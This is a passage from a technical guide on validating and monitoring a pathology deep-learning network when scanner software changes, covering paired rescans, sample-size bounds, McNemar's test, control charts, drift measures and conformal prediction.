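3. Scan them twice under the old software to measure the ordinary variation.
4. Install the update on one scanner and scan the slides again.
5. Compare the image files, the colours, the scores and the calls.
6. Release the update for routine use, hold it or roll it back.

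A laboratory with two scanners can update one and leave the other alone. Janowczyk and colleagues recommend running the validated system and the updated one in parallel on a subset of slides, then moving routine work over gradually once the results agree. Two scanners also differ in their lamps and sensors, so the laboratory should compare them before the update too.

### Choosing the slides

A test set of obvious cancers and plainly healthy tissue would make almost any update look safe, because such slides score far from the threshold. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle Biopsies* (2026) lists cases that a laboratory's own test set should contain, including very small cancers, tumours on the border between two growth patterns, inflammation, benign tissue that resembles cancer, and slides with many artefacts. The mix should also match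 the laboratory's patients. The study's own test set had only four cancers of the lowest grade, so it is a weak guide for a hospital that sees many of them.

Difficult tissue does not always get a borderline score, so the laboratory should also pick slides that scored close to the threshold. The model's calls on these slides change most easily, so they help reveal an update's effect, but overrepresenting them exaggerates the effect on routine work. Suppose one routine slide in ten is borderline, and an update changes the calls on 8 of 100 borderline test slides and on none of 100 others. Calls changed on 4% of the test slides, but the expected rate in routine work is 0.1 × 8%, or 0.8%.

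Borderline slides chosen by their archived scores also need a fresh scan before the update, as a baseline for measuring the change. A slide that scored just above the threshold last year may have done so only because of that day's focus and alignment, and a second scan could put it below the threshold without any update.

### Reference slides that fade

Old scans are also a poor baseline because the glass slides themselves change. Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected by preanalytical factors*, compared new scans of 68 stored colorectal cancer slides with scans from 2012 to 2014, when the slides were fresh. An analysis program measured a tumour area within 10% of the original on only 18 slides, and generally found less tumour on the new scans. The scanner may also have changed over those years, so fading may not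 explain all of the difference. New sections from the stored tissue blocks had a matching tumour area in only 3 of 31 cases.

Light makes stains fade faster. In *Color restoration based on digital pathology image*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) left breast cancer slides in sunlight and scanned them weekly for eight weeks. The pink stain had faded markedly after the first week, but the nuclei kept their colour longer. A network that recognises cells did very badly on the faded images. Slides in a closed cabinet should last much better, but *Image processing in digital pathology* reports that antibody stains had yellowed after seven months.

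A laboratory that compares today's scan of a slide with last year's could blame the update for a change in the stain. The effects of the update and the stain change could also cancel out, hiding a real problem. Scanning the slides within a few days, before and after the update, avoids both errors. Storing them in the dark makes them last longer.

Restaining can make a valuable but weakly stained slide usable again. Skrede and colleagues restained 39 weakly stained sections before comparing five scanners. After restaining, the network outlined tumours about as accurately as before on all but one section, where it had originally found no tumour. Because restaining in effect produces a different slide, it has to be done before the pre-update scan.

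Manufactured test objects offer a steadier reference for colour. *Development of a multi-scanner facility for data acquisition for digital pathology artificial intelligence* (Humphries, Kaye and colleagues, 2023) describes a centre in Leeds with 15 scanners from nine manufacturers. Staff scan control slides every day, including ordinary tissue and their own test objects, and can compare the images over long periods. Test objects can reveal a change in a scanner's colours, but testing whether the network still finds cancer requires tissue.

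### Comparing the images

Comparing the scanner's settings before and after an update is the quickest check. The Leeds staff record each scanner's ICC profile, compression method and compression quality daily. A laboratory that also compares the microns per pixel can catch a wrong scale before it examines any scores.

To compare colour, the laboratory calculates Delta E between matching regions of the two scans. The regions should contain stained tissue, since clear glass can hide a change in the colour matrix. Averaging the colour over a small region helps because two scans rarely line up perfectly. If they are one pixel apart, comparing single pixels will match some nuclei with the paler tissue beside them and give a large Delta E even though no colour has changed.

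Because of the same averaging, Delta E barely changes when sharpness does, so sharpness needs a separate measure, such as the contrast at the edges of nuclei. The laboratory should also check that the new scan includes all the tissue on the slide. An update that changes how the scanner finds tissue could leave out a faint fragment, and the network could not then score it.

Networks differ in their sensitivity to colour, so no single Delta E limit guarantees that every network will keep working. Whether the update is acceptable should depend on the scores and calls. The image comparison is most useful for explaining a change in the scores.

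### How many slides are enough

Suppose an update would change the calls on a share $p$ of all routine slides. If the laboratory tests $n$ randomly chosen slides, the probability that none of their calls change is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest change rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the 95% upper bound. For larger samples it is close to $3/n$.

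The hypothetical laboratory with cancer on one fifth of its slides illustrates the bound. An update that lowers every score by 0.8 would change 15% of its calls. A drop of 0.2 would change 4.6% of them and lower sensitivity from 84% to 79%. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a random sample would contain no changed calls, ignoring ordinary scan variation.

| Slides tested | Upper bound if no call changes | Chance of missing a drop of 0.8 | Chance of missing a drop of 0.2 |
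|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 52% | 83% |
| 20 | 14% | 4% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | Under 0.1% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With four slides, the laboratory would miss even the large drop about half the time. With sixty, it would almost certainly detect the large drop and would usually detect the small one.

The bound is weaker for cancers than for all slides because fewer slides contain cancer. If 60 of the 300 slides contain cancer and no call changes, the update could still change the calls on up to 4.9% of cancers. The formula works for any kind of error. In Geneva's two-week survey, HPyloriDet missed none of 33 positive slides, but on that evidence alone its true miss rate could be as high as 8.7%.

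### Why scores reveal a shift sooner than calls

A call changes only when the score crosses the threshold, so most slides contribute nothing to a count of changed calls even if all their scores have moved. The scores themselves use the information from every slide. For each slide the laboratory calculates

$$d_i = s_{i,\text{new}} - s_{i,\text{old}},$$

and then takes the average of these differences.

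In a hypothetical test, ordinary variation between two scans gives the differences in score a standard deviation of 0.2, and the update lowers every score by 0.2. With 20 slides, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would typically run from −0.29 to −0.11, which excludes zero. But there would be a 39% chance that no call changed on any of the 20 slides. A paired t-test, the standard test for an average difference, would detect the shift 80% of the time with ten slides.

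Most of this gain comes from pairing. If the laboratory instead compared one week's slides with the next week's, differences between patients would obscure the scanner's effect, and the laboratory would need about 640 slides from each week for the same 80% chance.

The laboratory should set a tolerance for the average difference and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the update is safe, because a small test can miss a real shift. In the example, a uniform drop of 0.1 would lower sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points. If the laboratory can accept that loss, it might set the tolerance at ±0.1. With 60 slides, the interval extends about 0.05 to either side of the average difference, so the update would pass if that difference were between -0.05 and 0.05.

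The average can still hide a loss of separation between cancer and disease-free slides. If cancer scores fall by 0.8 while the others stay the same, and cancers make up one fifth of the test set, the average falls by only 0.16. The laboratory therefore needs to calculate the differences separately for the two groups. It should also look at individual slides with large changes, because the average barely moves if a blur filter removes the tumour patches from one slide.

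### When McNemar's test applies

McNemar's test is for paired calls, where each slide has a positive or negative result under both versions. It ignores the slides whose calls stay the same. If $b$ slides go from positive to negative and $c$ go from negative to positive, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the update has no tendency in either direction, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. When few calls change, an exact version of the test treats each change as a fair coin toss. With 12 changes to negative and 3 to positive, the exact p-value is 0.035, which suggests a tendency towards negative results. The exact test needs at least six changed calls to reach the usual 5% level, and if only six change, all must change in the same direction.

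The test detects whether calls change more often in one direction than the other, so it misses changes that balance out. If 10 of 300 slides changed to negative and 10 to positive, the p-value would be 1, even though the update had changed one call in fifteen. A laboratory should therefore also limit the total number of changes. Running the test on only the cancer slides shows whether sensitivity has changed, and running it on only the disease-free slides shows whether specificity has changed.

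McNemar's test requires paired results, so it is unsuitable for comparing two different sets of slides. A laboratory also should not enter hundreds of patches from a few slides as separate cases. Patches from one slide tend to change together, so the p-value would be far too small.

### Release, hold or roll back

The response depends on what has changed as well as on how much.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
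|---|---|---|
| Colours differ, but scores and calls stay within tolerance | The network tolerates the new images | Release the update and keep the new scans for comparison |
| All scores move by a similar amount | A score shift | Hold, then test a new threshold or a score correction |
| Cancer and disease-free scores move closer together | A loss of separation | Roll back, or keep the network off until its developers have adapted it |
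| The recorded scale or another setting is wrong | A configuration error | Correct the setting and repeat the test |

*EASE* describes a written rule of this kind from brain imaging, where software measures the volume of slow-growing tumours. After an update to the analysis software, the team processes 20 reference scans again. If the tumour outlines stay the same, the team can release the update. If they change, an expert grades them again, and the team can release the update if the grades are at least as good as before. The team defines a volume difference of more than 25% in any accepted case as substantial.

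That rule has to be adjusted for slide scanners. An analysis update works on the same files, so the old and new results can match exactly, but a scanner update requires new scans. Because no two scans are identical, the tolerance has to be based on how much the repeat scans under the old software vary.

Rolling back the update is possible only if the laboratory still has the old program and its settings, and if the manufacturer allows it. It may also be unwise, since some updates contain security fixes. In either case, the laboratory can keep the update and switch off the deep-learning model until the test is complete. If HPyloriDet fails in Geneva, the fallback is likewise for pathologists to read the slides unaided.

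Changing the threshold or adding a score correction may require a new validation. Janowczyk and colleagues warn that adjusting the algorithm may create a new version of the tool, which the earlier validation would no longer cover. They would first try to restore the scanner, or whatever else has changed upstream, to its earlier state.

### The College of American Pathologists' guidance

The best-known standard for testing whole-slide imaging is a College of American Pathologists guideline, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*, which appeared online in May 2021. In it, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2022) recommend testing at least 60 cases for each use, such as routine stained sections, and another 20 for an additional use such as antibody stains. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses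 agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should look for the cause and try to fix it.

Under the guideline, laboratories should also have procedures for changes that could affect clinical results. The 2013 version was stricter on paper. It required revalidation after a significant change to any component, as quoted in the College of American Pathologists' *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology* (2019). The college's *If/Then Statements* (2021) add some practical detail to the newer wording.

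| Change | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Replacement scanner of the same make and model | Compare images of the same slides from both scanners, which the College calls a function check |
| Replacement scanner of a different make or model | Full validation |
| Software upgrade from the same vendor | Compare images from the old and new versions, then possibly a function check or partial validation |
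| Completely different viewing software | Compare images first, then decide whether full validation is necessary |

The amount of testing a software upgrade needs depends on the "criticality and extent of the upgrade". The College's statements do not mention scanner firmware, the software built into the device, but an upgrade from the same vendor could reasonably include it. The College lets the laboratory judge how extensive an upgrade is, which is difficult when the release notes give so little detail.

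### Whether a standard for human readers is enough for a network

Evans and colleagues wrote their guideline for pathologists who interpret images by eye, and they state that it contains no recommendations on automated image analysis. Laboratories have still borrowed from it. The College's 2019 teaching case applies the 2013 principles to a hypothetical network for cervical biopsies, because no specific guidance existed at the time. In the case, the laboratory tests the network on 200 biopsies, and its medical director requires at least 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

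Some of the same principles apply to networks. A network, like a pathologist, needs a test on realistic cases in the setting where the laboratory will use it. But the minimum of 60 cases is a poor guide for testing a network. Evans and colleagues kept that minimum because studies with more cases did not find better or worse agreement between pathologists' diagnoses on glass and on screen, which does not indicate how many slides would reveal a shift in a network's scores.

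The 95% figure is even less suitable. It is the average agreement in 33 studies, and pathologists sometimes disagree with themselves when they read the same glass slide twice. A network gives the same result for the same image, so any changes in its calls beyond those seen between ordinary repeat scans need an explanation. Suppose a test set has 60 slides, 12 of them with cancer, and the network detects all 12 before an update but only 9 afterwards. If its other calls stay the same, overall agreement is 95%, but sensitivity has fallen from 100% to 75%.

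A function check by eye is weaker still, as the hospital with the new blood stain discovered. A network is easier to test than a person in one respect, though, because it retains nothing from one scan to the next, so a laboratory can run the old and new scans on the same day. Pathologists in one experiment cited by Evans and colleagues still recognised 40% of cases after two weeks.

The human standard is a sensible starting point for testing the scanner, but it is not sufficient for the network. The College of American Pathologists seems to accept that such software needs its own checks. In a 2024 comment to a US advisory committee, it wrote that software updates affecting machine-learning components require "a practical and appropriate re-verification of performance".

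### Change control in Geneva

In Geneva University Hospitals' guide, published in July 2026, Janowczyk and colleagues place upgrades of scanner hardware or firmware under change control, like a new staining instrument or reagent. Each of these changes triggers revalidation of whatever depends on the slides or images, explicitly including the networks.

The amount of testing should match the size of the change. For an upgrade within the same scanner model, the guide suggests measuring Delta E on a reference slide and checking that the network's outputs stay within limits the laboratory set beforehand. The guide gives no universal limits because the acceptable error depends on the tool's purpose. A screening tool must miss very few cases, while a tool that triggers further tests may need to avoid false alarms.

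For HPyloriDet, staff select four representative slides per scanner model each quarter and check that the results are consistent across devices and that the diagnoses still agree. They repeat the check after events such as a scanner software update. Geneva routinely uses the tool with two scanner models, so a full round takes eight slides.

Four slides are a very small sample if the check compares only the model's diagnoses. If all four stay the same, the true change rate could still be as high as 53%. The check can catch a gross failure, such as a wrong scale that affects every slide, but it could easily miss a moderate loss of sensitivity.

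The patch scores could make the check more informative. During validation, HPyloriDet had to reproduce the scores of a slide's top twenty patches to two decimal places when it analysed the same file again. A general fall in these scores after an update would therefore suggest that the images had changed. But eighty patches from four slides cannot represent the laboratory's whole range of cases, so Geneva also has automated monitoring to catch drift that the manual check misses.

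### Validating scanners and algorithms separately

Newer recommendations from the Digital Pathology Association deal with networks directly. In *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Silberman, Parwani and colleagues (2026) recommend validating the scanning process and the algorithm separately. They also recommend concordance studies, which test whether an algorithm gives consistent results on different scanners.

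Silberman explains the reasoning in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, an interview with Allerton (2026). Scanner validation examines focus, colour, resolution and compression, while algorithm validation compares the algorithm's results with a clinical reference standard. If a laboratory tests only the two together, it may find a drop in accuracy without knowing whether the scanner or the algorithm caused it. He also argues that fully revalidating every algorithm on every scanner would use a lot of resources and slow adoption without clearly making patients safer. A concordance study is an alternative that uses fewer resources.

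This advice conflicts less than it appears to with the College's guideline, under which laboratories should validate the entire imaging system and need not test each component separately. A pathologist reads slides using the scanner, viewer and screen together, so a test of the whole system covers all three. A network usually analyzes the scanner's images without the viewer or screen, so it needs its own test.

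Validating the scanner and the network separately is not enough. An updated scanner could meet every specification for colour and focus, and the network could have excellent results on the old images, but neither result would show how the network performs on the new images. A paired rescan tests this with a concordance study, which compares the network's scores on the same slides scanned under both software versions. If the scores disagree, comparing the images helps to locate the fault.

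### Workload and risk

The machine time for a paired rescan is modest. At its usual speed, HPyloriDet could process 60 slides in just under two hours and 300 in about nine. A Leica GT 450 holds 450 slides at once, but some smaller scanners hold six or fewer.

Staff time is harder to find. Somebody has to retrieve the slides, confirm their diagnoses and investigate the calls that change after the update. Janowczyk and colleagues estimate that the first validation plan for a tool takes about 100 hours and later ones about 10, plus fewer than 10 for the statistics and the report. These figures are for validating a whole tool, so an update test that reuses the slides and the plan should take less time. Janowczyk and colleagues also believe a smaller hospital could manage with three main roles: a pathologist, an engineer and a quality officer. The Leeds centre employs the equivalent of eight full-time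 staff to run its scanners, which few hospital laboratories could match.

Skipping the test after an update can put many patients' results at risk. HPyloriDet analyses about 100 slides a week. If Geneva relied only on its quarterly check, an update installed the day after a check could affect about 1,300 slides before the next one.

The tool saves Geneva's pathologists just under 10 seconds per case, so switching it off during testing would add roughly 16 minutes of work for 100 slides a week. A hospital with such a tool has little reason to rush the test. It can install an urgent security fix on the scanner right away and leave the tool off until the test is finished.

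Frequent updates require more testing. *Swiss digital pathology recommendations* (2024) advises laboratories to have a written procedure for updating AI systems and to weigh the frequency of updates against the cost of revalidation. A laboratory could do the same for its scanners by installing several minor updates together and testing them once, but if the scores then changed, it would be harder to tell which update was responsible.

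Silberman argues that a tool that highlights areas for a pathologist needs different evidence from one that reaches a diagnosis on its own. For a highlighting tool, comparing scores on 60 well-chosen slides seems a reasonable test of a minor update. A network that decides which slides no pathologist will read needs far stronger evidence. To show with 95% confidence that such a network still detects more than 99% of the cancers it detected before an update, a laboratory would have to rescan 299 slides on which it had detected cancer, with none turning negative.

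## Monitoring a network in routine use

A paired rescan helps only if the laboratory knows about a change in advance. But an engineer can assign a new ICC profile remotely, and a lamp can fade unnoticed. Laboratories therefore also monitor their networks' inputs and outputs during routine work to catch changes that nobody reported.

Much of the monitoring doesn't require a diagnosis. The laboratory can measure the colour, brightness and sharpness of each image as soon as the scanner saves it, and minutes later it also has the network's internal features, score and classification. It has to wait for the pathologist's report only to count the network's errors.

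### Control charts

The simplest output to follow is the share of slides that the network calls positive. A control chart plots this share each day around its usual value, $p$. With $n$ slides a day, the usual alarm limits lie three standard deviations ("three sigma") from $p$:

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In the earlier example of a score shift, an update lowers every score by 0.8, and the share of slides called positive falls from 29.5% to 14.5%. At 200 slides a day, the control limits for the daily share are 19.8% and 39.2%, and the share on the first day after the update has a 98% chance of falling below the lower limit. By the end of that day, the network has missed about ten more cancers than usual.

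At a small laboratory with 20 slides a day, the chart's lower limit is below zero, so it could not raise an alarm even if the network called every slide negative. The laboratory has to pool its results over several days. Pooling five days of slides gives a 63% chance of an alarm, and pooling ten days gives 98%. The laboratory also misses about ten extra cancers over the two working weeks before the alarm.

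Smaller shifts are much harder to catch. If every score fell by 0.2, the share called positive would be 25.0%, and even at 200 slides a day the chance of an alarm would be only 4% per day. Janowczyk and colleagues suggest applying Westgard rules, from clinical chemistry, or Nelson rules, from industrial quality control. Both sets detect patterns over several days. One Westgard rule raises an alarm after four results in a row beyond the same one-sigma limit. One Nelson rule does so after nine in a row on the same side of the centre line, and another after six in a row that steadily rise or fall, as they might with a fading lamp.

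After the drop of 0.2, there is a 58% chance that the first nine days all fall below the centre line, but only a 32% chance that any of them falls below the three-sigma limit. Adding rules also increases the number of false alarms. When nothing is wrong, the three-sigma rule raises a false alarm about every 370 days and the nine-in-a-row rule about every 500.

A chart of the average score detects a shift more readily than a chart of calls because it uses how far each score has moved. At 20 slides a day, it would have a 42% chance of catching the 0.8 drop on the first day. The table gives the chance of a first-day alarm at 200 slides a day, using three-sigma limits. The last column is for a chart of sensitivity, which the laboratory can draw only once it has the diagnoses.

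| Change | Share called positive | Average score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by 0.8 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| All scores fall by 0.2 | 4% | 21% | 3% |
| Only cancer scores fall by 0.8 | 7% | 8% | 86% |
| Cancer rises from 20% to 40% of slides | 87% | 90% | Under 1% |

The third row is the most worrying because sensitivity falls to 58%, as in the first row, but the two charts that need no diagnoses would probably stay within their limits. In the last row, these charts would probably raise an alarm even though the network works as well as before.

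These figures assume that slides are independent, which is rarely true because one patient often has several slides. With ten slides per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between their calls, the lower limit for the share called positive would have to drop from 19.8% to about 11%. The chance of catching the large shift on the first day would then be about 23%. A laboratory should therefore base its limits on its own past day-to-day variation, not on the formula alone.

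### Geneva's automated monitoring

For HPyloriDet, Geneva's *H. pylori* network, Janowczyk and colleagues track the ratio of positive to negative calls. They also track the score distribution separately for slides called positive and slides called negative. They don't give alarm limits or report how often an alarm has been justified.

Plotting the scores of positive and negative slides separately can help to locate a change, but the group averages can understate its size. When every score in the hypothetical laboratory falls by 0.8, the average for positive slides falls only from 1.96 to 1.78, because the slides that drop below the threshold leave the group. The average for negative slides falls from −0.25 to −0.77. A laboratory that charted only the positive slides would greatly underestimate the shift.

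Geneva also monitors the images with HistoQC, an open-source program that measures image properties and marks artefacts. GrandQC is a newer open-source tool that uses neural networks to find tissue and outline artefacts. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* (Borrecho, Nina and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on all 544 biopsy slides from one day at a Portuguese laboratory. GrandQC took a median of 24 seconds per slide and marked a median of 1.46% of the tissue as artefact, mostly dark spots or blur.

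A chart of how much tissue is blurred on each scanner could reveal a problem with a new focusing method. Borrecho and colleagues cite an experiment in which moderate blur, still subtle to the eye, made a network classify 4.95% of tumours as benign.

Neither program is certain to flag an image whose colours have all changed together. GrandQC sorts tissue into folds, dark spots, pen marks, air bubbles or slide edges, blur and clean tissue, but has no class for a wrong overall colour. A new tone curve that darkens every nucleus by 7 to 9 levels creates no fold or bubble. GrandQC's developers also used images from 19 centres and several scanners, so it has probably learned to ignore moderate colour differences.

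HistoQC's artefact masks can miss such a change for the same reason, but the program also records each slide's brightness and contrast, and a laboratory can catch the change by charting these numbers. Suppose the average brightness of tissue varies between slides with a standard deviation of 12 levels. The average over a day's 200 slides then has three-sigma limits of about 2.5 levels either way, so a darkening of 7 levels would almost certainly set off an alarm on the first day. A new batch of stain could also set off the alarm.

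### Comparing whole distributions

An average can stay the same while the spread of the scores changes. A two-sample test compares all the recent scores with a reference set from a period when the network worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most common, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. After the drop of 0.8, the largest gap is 26 percentage points, while the gap at the operating threshold is 15 points. With 200 new scores and 1,000 reference scores, the largest gap must be at least about 10.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. The drop of 0.2 produces a gap of only about 7 points, so the test would often miss it.

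Features need a different test because each image has hundreds of them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how similar images are within each set and between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}.$$

Here $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity over pairs of images. If nothing has changed, an old and a new image are about as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the "old" and "new" labels and recalculates the result.

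Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, proposed a measure called representation shift, which uses the last convolutional layer of the network itself. For each of the layer's $L$ filters, they compare the distribution of average outputs on reference images, $p_{r,i}$, with the distribution on new images, $p_{\theta,i}$:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W(p_{r,i},\,p_{\theta,i}).$$

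$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values of one distribution would have to move to match the other.

Stacke and colleagues trained small networks to find tumour in lymph-node patches from one scanner model, then tested them on two others. One network's accuracy fell from 88.0% on the original scanner to 51.2% and 78.4% on the others. Accuracy tended to be lower where representation shift, which they calculated from the network's last-layer features, was larger. The two were only loosely related, and they call the measure coarse. Aubreville's distance, which also used last-layer features, had almost no relation to accuracy.

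The earlier example of nuclear texture shows one reason for the loose match. If an update lowers the texture feature by 0.4 on every slide, $W$ is 0.4 for that feature. If it lowers the feature by 0.4 only on the one fifth of slides with cancer, $W$ is 0.08. The second change has a smaller $W$ but is worse, because a new threshold cannot undo it.

Measuring only the tissue that matters most to the network's output can reduce this dilution. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology* for networks that classify a whole slide and give each patch a weight, called attention. Their Fréchet Domain Distance takes the 64 patches with the most attention on each slide, averages their features, and compares the mean and covariance of these averages between two collections of slides.

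The Fréchet distance was tested with ten versions of a network that finds breast cancer in lymph nodes. When calculated from the top 64 patches, it had an average correlation of 0.70 with the loss of performance, compared with 0.56 for representation shift on the same patches. Its correlation fell to 0.49 when all patches were used. The tests compared hospitals, types of surgery and types of tumour, so the result may not hold for scanner updates.

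### Shifts that do no harm

A large measured shift can also be harmless. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a pathology vision-language model on image patches from Camelyon17. Three hospitals with the same scanner served as the reference, and two others had different scanners and staining. Four measures of shift, including MMD, were far above normal at both new hospitals, but AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the four measures, was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

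Other studies support this. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), MMD and a classifier trained to tell old data from new detected a shift in every task, but neither could distinguish severe failures from harmless changes. The experiment used tabular data, not images. In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Methods to Assess Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts in Medical Imaging*, Hinke (2025) compared 44 tissue samples on five scanners and concluded that tests on scores are better understood as rough indicators of lost performance, while MMD may flag irrelevant changes.

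Guan and Zhou therefore also measured the model's confidence, calculated as twice the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 0.5. Confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where AUC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. But two hospitals are a small test. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.29 between a similar confidence measure and the loss of performance, and the correlation varied widely among their ten networks.

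A score shift can raise a network's apparent confidence. When every score in the hypothetical laboratory falls by 0.8, the network misses more cancers, yet the average distance from the threshold grows from 1.17 to 1.63 because most slides are disease-free and move further below it.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking disagreement between models instead of the size of the shift in the data, to avoid alarms about harmless changes. The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

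### Telling a scanner change from a change in patients

A score shift and a fall in cancer prevalence can leave a network calling the same share of slides positive. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* describes a way to separate such cases without diagnoses, by using both scores and features:

1. Compare the new scores and features with the reference set. If neither differs significantly, stop.
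2. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores, and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed.
4. If the images have changed, compare the scores again. If resampling has removed an earlier difference in scores, conclude that prevalence has changed as well.

The features come from a network trained without diagnostic labels, because a network trained for one diagnosis may ignore other changes in the image. In mammography, with 250 examinations, tests on scores detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The score tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence, of which the feature tests detected fewer than half on average. The experiment did not measure lost accuracy, so some of the scanner changes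 that the score tests missed may have been harmless.

With 500 images, or 250 examinations in mammography, the full method correctly identified scanner and other acquisition changes 89% of the time on average. With 1,000 images, it recognised when acquisition and prevalence had changed at the same time in 77% to 100% of trials, depending on the collection. The collections contained chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs but no pathology slides.

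The method can still wrongly attribute the scanner's effect to a change in patients. If an update lowers scores much as a fall in cancer prevalence would, step 2 underestimates prevalence and step 4 may wrongly report a mixed shift. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner setting from a new group of patients whose tissue looks different.

### Conformal prediction as an alarm

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one and limits how often the set may omit the correct diagnosis. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a system that finds and grades prostate cancer.

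The method needs a calibration set of slides with known diagnoses. Suppose the network gives a new slide a 60% probability of cancer and the laboratory wants 95% confidence, which means a cutoff of 5%. If 12% of the cancers in the calibration set had a predicted cancer probability of 60% or less, "cancer" is included in the slide's prediction set because 12% is above the cutoff. If only 2% of the benign slides had a predicted benign probability of 40% or less, "benign" is left out. If the prediction set contains both diagnoses or neither, the slide goes to a pathologist.

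With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, the system made one error in detecting cancer on 794 biopsies from the original laboratory and scanners, compared with 14 errors without it. But it flagged 22% of the biopsies for a pathologist. On 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, it made 3 errors instead of 44 and flagged 80%.

Olsson and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the scanner. They trained the system on Aperio images alone and tested it on 449 slides scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit on the Aperio images but exceeded it on the Hamamatsu images. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, but only 10 to 12 when the laboratory was also new. This is some of the best evidence for an alarm that detects scanner changes in pathology, though the study tested a new scanner rather than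 a software update.

Measuring the error rate requires true diagnoses. Without them, a laboratory can chart the share of flagged slides, but that share can stay low even when errors rise sharply. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on a new group of patients. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the true answer, fell from 0.97 to as low as 0.22. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, so a chart of flagged cases would not have revealed the drop.

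Changes in case mix can cause false alarms here too. According to *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the coverage guarantee can fail when the images or the proportions of the diagnoses change. Olsson's version calibrates each diagnosis separately, which should protect it from a change in proportions alone. After a change in the images, the laboratory has to recalibrate. In the *Pitfalls* experiment, recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new Camelyon17 hospitals restored coverage.

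### Checking against diagnoses

Comparing the network's calls with signed reports is the most direct check on its accuracy, and the chart of sensitivity in the earlier table can show a loss of separation that doesn't appear in the other charts. The comparison requires diagnoses in a form that software can read. Janowczyk and colleagues note that hospitals often keep diagnoses in free-text reports, and they expect language models to make the information easier to extract.

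Signed reports are not fully independent of the network's marks. Geneva's guide also calls for regular audits, in which a qualified person rereads a selection of cases without the tool. An audit has to include enough slides classified as negative, because these include the missed cancers. In the hypothetical laboratory, the drop of 0.8 raises the share of cancers among negative slides from 4.5% to 9.8%. The laboratory would have to reread about 150 negative slides for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

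The choice of slides to audit also matters. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests that sampling a wide variety of cases may detect a change in prevalence better than choosing the cases the model is least sure about. An audit limited to borderline slides would also miss a cancer whose score an update had pushed far below the threshold.

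Geneva's pathologists can report errors during routine work by moving a wrongly classified patch into the correct group in their viewer. Several similar reports in a week can be an early warning, although people notice a false mark more easily than a missing one. The hospital also takes part in an external scheme that assesses cutting, staining and scanning, but the scheme's digital part covers only haematoxylin and eosin slides, not the antibody-stained slides that HPyloriDet analyses.

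### Limiting false alarms

A laboratory that follows many measurements will get false alarms even if nothing changes. Ten independent charts with three-sigma limits would produce a false alarm about every 37 days, and a daily two-sample test at the 5% level would produce one about every 20 days. The laboratory can set stricter limits or require a second day's results before acting on a small change.

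Each scanner also needs its own chart. Suppose two scanners handle 100 slides a day each and only one receives the update that lowers scores by 0.8. A chart for that scanner has a 63% chance of an alarm on the first day, while a pooled chart has a 22% chance. The other scanner serves as a control. If both charts move, the cause is probably a change in the patients or the stain. This works best if staff divide each type of case evenly between the scanners. If one scanner receives all the prostate biopsies, a busy week in the urology clinic could look like a scanner fault.

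For every slide, the laboratory should log the scanner, its software version and ICC profile, the compression settings, the microns per pixel, and the versions of the file reader and the network. The same record should include the dates of repairs and new stain batches. When an alarm sounds, staff can check whether the change began with one of these events.

A laboratory that uses Unsupervised Prediction Alignment has to chart the raw scores, because the method returns the corrected scores to their old distribution whatever caused the change.

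### When an alarm sounds

How urgently the laboratory needs to respond depends on how it uses the network. If a pathologist reads every slide anyway, staff can switch the network off while they investigate. If the network decides which slides a pathologist reads, the laboratory should immediately return to having pathologists read every slide.

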